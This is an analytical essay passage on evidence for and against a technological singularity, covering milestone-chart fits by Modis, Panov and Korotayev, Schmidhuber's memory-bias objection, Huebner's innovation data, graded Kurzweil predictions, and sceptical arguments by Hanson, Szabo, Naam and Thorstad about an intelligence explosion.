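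He is frank about the timelines' weaknesses. Only one covered the whole period with dates. Another had no dates, so he added them, and a third consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class.

The chart also doesn't measure change directly. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one, and then assumed that all milestones were about equally important. This gives

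change = constant / time until the next milestone

so a shorter gap automatically counts as more change. If the Internet matters less than farming did, the chart exaggerates recent change.

Modis fitted two curves to the results. In the first, change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, roughly doubling each time. Because the time between milestones also roughly halves, this curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The second curve rises and then falls, as the growth rate does along an S-curve.

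| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit has failed, since it put infinite change in about 2022. The S-curve hasn't done very well either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts AI as a milestone. If we date it to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it came about 13 years after the exponential's date and 11 years before the S-curve's.

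The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of 20 turning points without knowing about Modis's. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two and found that their authors had no sources in common and often chose different events. Yet nearly the same formula fits both:

milestones per year = about 2 / years left until the singularity

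The best-fitting date is 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev was astonished by the match. He also pointed out that the curve is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil had called it exponential.

The formula accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in each list, which is less impressive than it sounds because the gaps in Modis's list range from billions of years to decades. Even if every gap were wrong by a factor of two, a straight line on a logarithmic scale could still account for about 98 per cent of the variation. The dates are also less certain than the fit suggests, because Panov had used a different method on his own list and got 2004.

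A stricter test is whether the milestones have kept coming. Under Korotayev's formula, each milestone falls about halfway between the previous one and 2029. After the Internet in 1995, there should have been new milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026, each comparable to the printing press. AI is an obvious candidate for one of them, but it is hard to name three more.

Korotayev reads the singularity date as roughly when acceleration gives way to slowdown, rather than as an explosion. He thinks the slowdown has already begun, as it did with population. This interpretation fits the missing milestones, but he bases it on the history of population and economic growth, since the formula alone contains no slowdown.

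### Do people just remember recent events better?

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has made a chart of this kind and suggested why the pattern might be an illusion. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he measured history in human lifetimes of about 80 years, counting back from a singularity around 2040. Great events seemed to fall 64 lifetimes before it (writing and the first civilisations), then 32, 16 and so on, down to half a lifetime (the end of the Cold War). He allowed each date an error of about 10 per cent. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he traced the pattern back 512 lifetimes, or about 40,000 years.

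He then wondered whether people and history books give equal space to longer and longer stretches of time as they go further back. Suppose a historian names five events from 10 to 100 years ago, five from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and five from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The average gap between events is 18 years in the most recent period, 180 in the middle one and 1,800 in the oldest. History would seem to accelerate a hundredfold even if important events had always happened at the same rate.

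This habit would produce almost exactly the curve that Korotayev found, with a singularity close to when the historian was writing. It would also explain why Modis and Panov agreed, since they worked separately but both looked back from around 2000. A chart made in 1900 should converge on the early twentieth century if Schmidhuber is right, and on roughly the same date as modern charts if the acceleration is real. Researchers could test this with old histories and encyclopedias.

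Modis raised the same doubt about his own data. A friend had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. Against that doubt, he argues that people recognised the importance of nuclear energy, the Internet and AI very quickly, so recent history probably contains no great milestones that everyone has missed. But the memory effect makes people forget old milestones and overrate new ones, which can happen even if they miss no recent ones.

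Memory can't account for all acceleration, because researchers can estimate the enormous growth in population, computing power and economic output without deciding which events were important. The objection about memory is serious only for milestone charts, which are the main evidence for a single acceleration running from the first stars to the present.

### S-curves as an alternative

Modis mainly argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. When growth reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, an exponential that matched the early growth is 15 per cent too high, and the difference becomes visible. So if growth still looks exponential, the ceiling must be at least about seven times the present level.

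Modis also thinks the ceiling can't be much higher than that. He assumes that a process can't seriously affect society until it has completed about 10 per cent of its growth, so technologies that already matter would have room for only about tenfold growth. Computing is a clear counterexample, since computers transformed banking and science decades ago and have become many thousands of times more powerful since.

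Modis expects successive versions of a technology to last longest in the middle of its growth and to replace each other faster as it approaches its limit. A warehouse worker who sees the product names on boxes change three times as often as before could infer that the technology has used up about 87 per cent of its potential growth. If that is right, shorter product cycles might mean that growth is about to end.

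His own dated forecasts show that S-curves can mislead as well, because knowing that growth must eventually stop doesn't help much in predicting when. He thought the Internet boom was over and that use would level off at 72 per cent of Americans and, within ten years, at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union. He expected a further wave only after that lull. Instead, about two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2022.

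### Innovation per person

In 2005 the American physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He counted over 7,000 important developments listed in a history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had since fallen to about seven developments a year per billion people, the same rate as in 1600.

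The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate of innovation per person produced about twelve times as many developments each year. But Huebner's finding counts against the idea that better-connected people each become more inventive, as does the fall in research productivity since the 1930s.

The futurist John Smart replied that much innovation now happens inside machines, where the people who compile such lists don't notice it. A new phone may look like the old one but contain thousands of improvements to its chips and software. He also thought innovation by humans could level off while innovation by machines sped up.

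Smart is probably right that the list misses a lot. The list also relies on historians' judgement, and they may need decades to see which recent work mattered. But if people overrate recent events, as Schmidhuber suggested, the list should have made modern innovation look faster than it was, and Huebner still found a decline. Smart's reply is of little use unless someone can measure the hidden improvements. Researchers have done this for computer chips and found no acceleration.

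### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many specific predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split them into separate statements and asked volunteers to grade each on a five-point scale from true to false.

| Predictions for | Graded by | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
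| 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | About as many right as wrong |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | More than half clearly false |

Kurzweil's score is higher partly because he counted predictions as essentially correct if they came true a year or two late. Armstrong thought getting about half right was good for ten-year forecasts. The results for 2019 were much worse, even though Kurzweil's theory is about long-term trends and should do better once short-term noise averages out.

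Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were about what people would do with technology. He predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. Speech recognition became very good, but most people kept typing. So a forecaster can be roughly right about computing power and still expect society to change much faster than it does. The grades on Kurzweil's predictions give more reason to doubt his account of life in 2045 than his forecast for AI in 2029, which now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

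### What sceptical futurists make of the causal claim

In 1998 Robin Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's singularity in the online magazine *Extropy*. Hanson doubted that smarter machines would necessarily improve themselves faster, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. The philosopher Max More added that even a superintelligence would depend on slower people and institutions for materials, money and permission.

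Hanson also rejects the idea that people can't foresee anything beyond a singularity. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes his answer to the claim that future minds will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish can't think abstractly, whereas people already have general theories of minds and can apply them to minds more capable than their own. His argument seems right for broad features such as competition and physical limits. But economists understand markets well and still can't predict which companies will dominate in thirty years. Vinge's later claim was also only that the future would become less predictable.

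Hanson thinks the world economy may soon jump to a much faster growth rate, as it did when farming and industry arrived, and might then double within weeks or months. He disagrees with Vinge mainly about whether one machine could quickly get far ahead of everyone else.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for proposing "smart contracts", was more dismissive in 2011. He granted that computers help to design better computers and that this could speed up growth for a while. But he argued that physics limits how much matter anyone can reach and use for computing, so every such growth curve must eventually flatten. However, Forethought's estimates leave room for at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective computing power, and growth could change the world completely long before it flattened.

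Szabo also expected specialised machines to beat any general intelligence in the market, but the leading AI products are general models that do many different jobs. He also predicted that machine learning would advance quickly wherever a computer could simulate the task accurately, and much more slowly elsewhere. That prediction has held up well, and METR's evidence of rapid acceleration likewise comes mainly from tasks with answers that are easy to check.

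The writer and software engineer Ramez Naam comes closest to testing the argument from interacting decision-makers. He wrote in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist, as large groups of people working together through computers. His examples included Google and Intel, which used its own chips to design better ones. Yet the percentage growth of both companies slowed as they got bigger, because negative feedback also affected them. Naam thus accepts that interaction can produce great capability, but denies that this leads to runaway growth.

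Company growth is an imperfect measure of this, because a firm that already sells to most of its market can't keep growing quickly, however good its products become. But Intel's chips didn't improve at an accelerating rate either. A stronger objection is that Intel still needed human engineers for most of the thinking, and couldn't make more of them by making more chips. An AI company may be able to add something close to human researchers by running more copies of its models. Vinding answers that even a million times as many programmers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy, so the whole economy would have to speed up with them. Whether he is right depends on how far software can improve without new hardware, which remains uncertain.

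The philosopher David Thorstad makes a careful case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He notes that defenders of the hypothesis usually expect machines to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence and that nobody has provided it.

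He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch are taken first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, and the population curve that once seemed to lead to infinity.

The chip figures don't clearly support Thorstad, however. The data from Bloom and colleagues imply that automating chip research could still set off an acceleration, though drug research is a much less favourable case. Thorstad is right that past growth doesn't prove future acceleration, but it could happen even as research productivity falls.

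Defenders of the hypothesis can also make a weaker claim. Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* that people should take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, which doesn't require it to be likely. Thorstad's objections are strongest against those who expect an explosion, and much weaker against someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance and wants to prepare.
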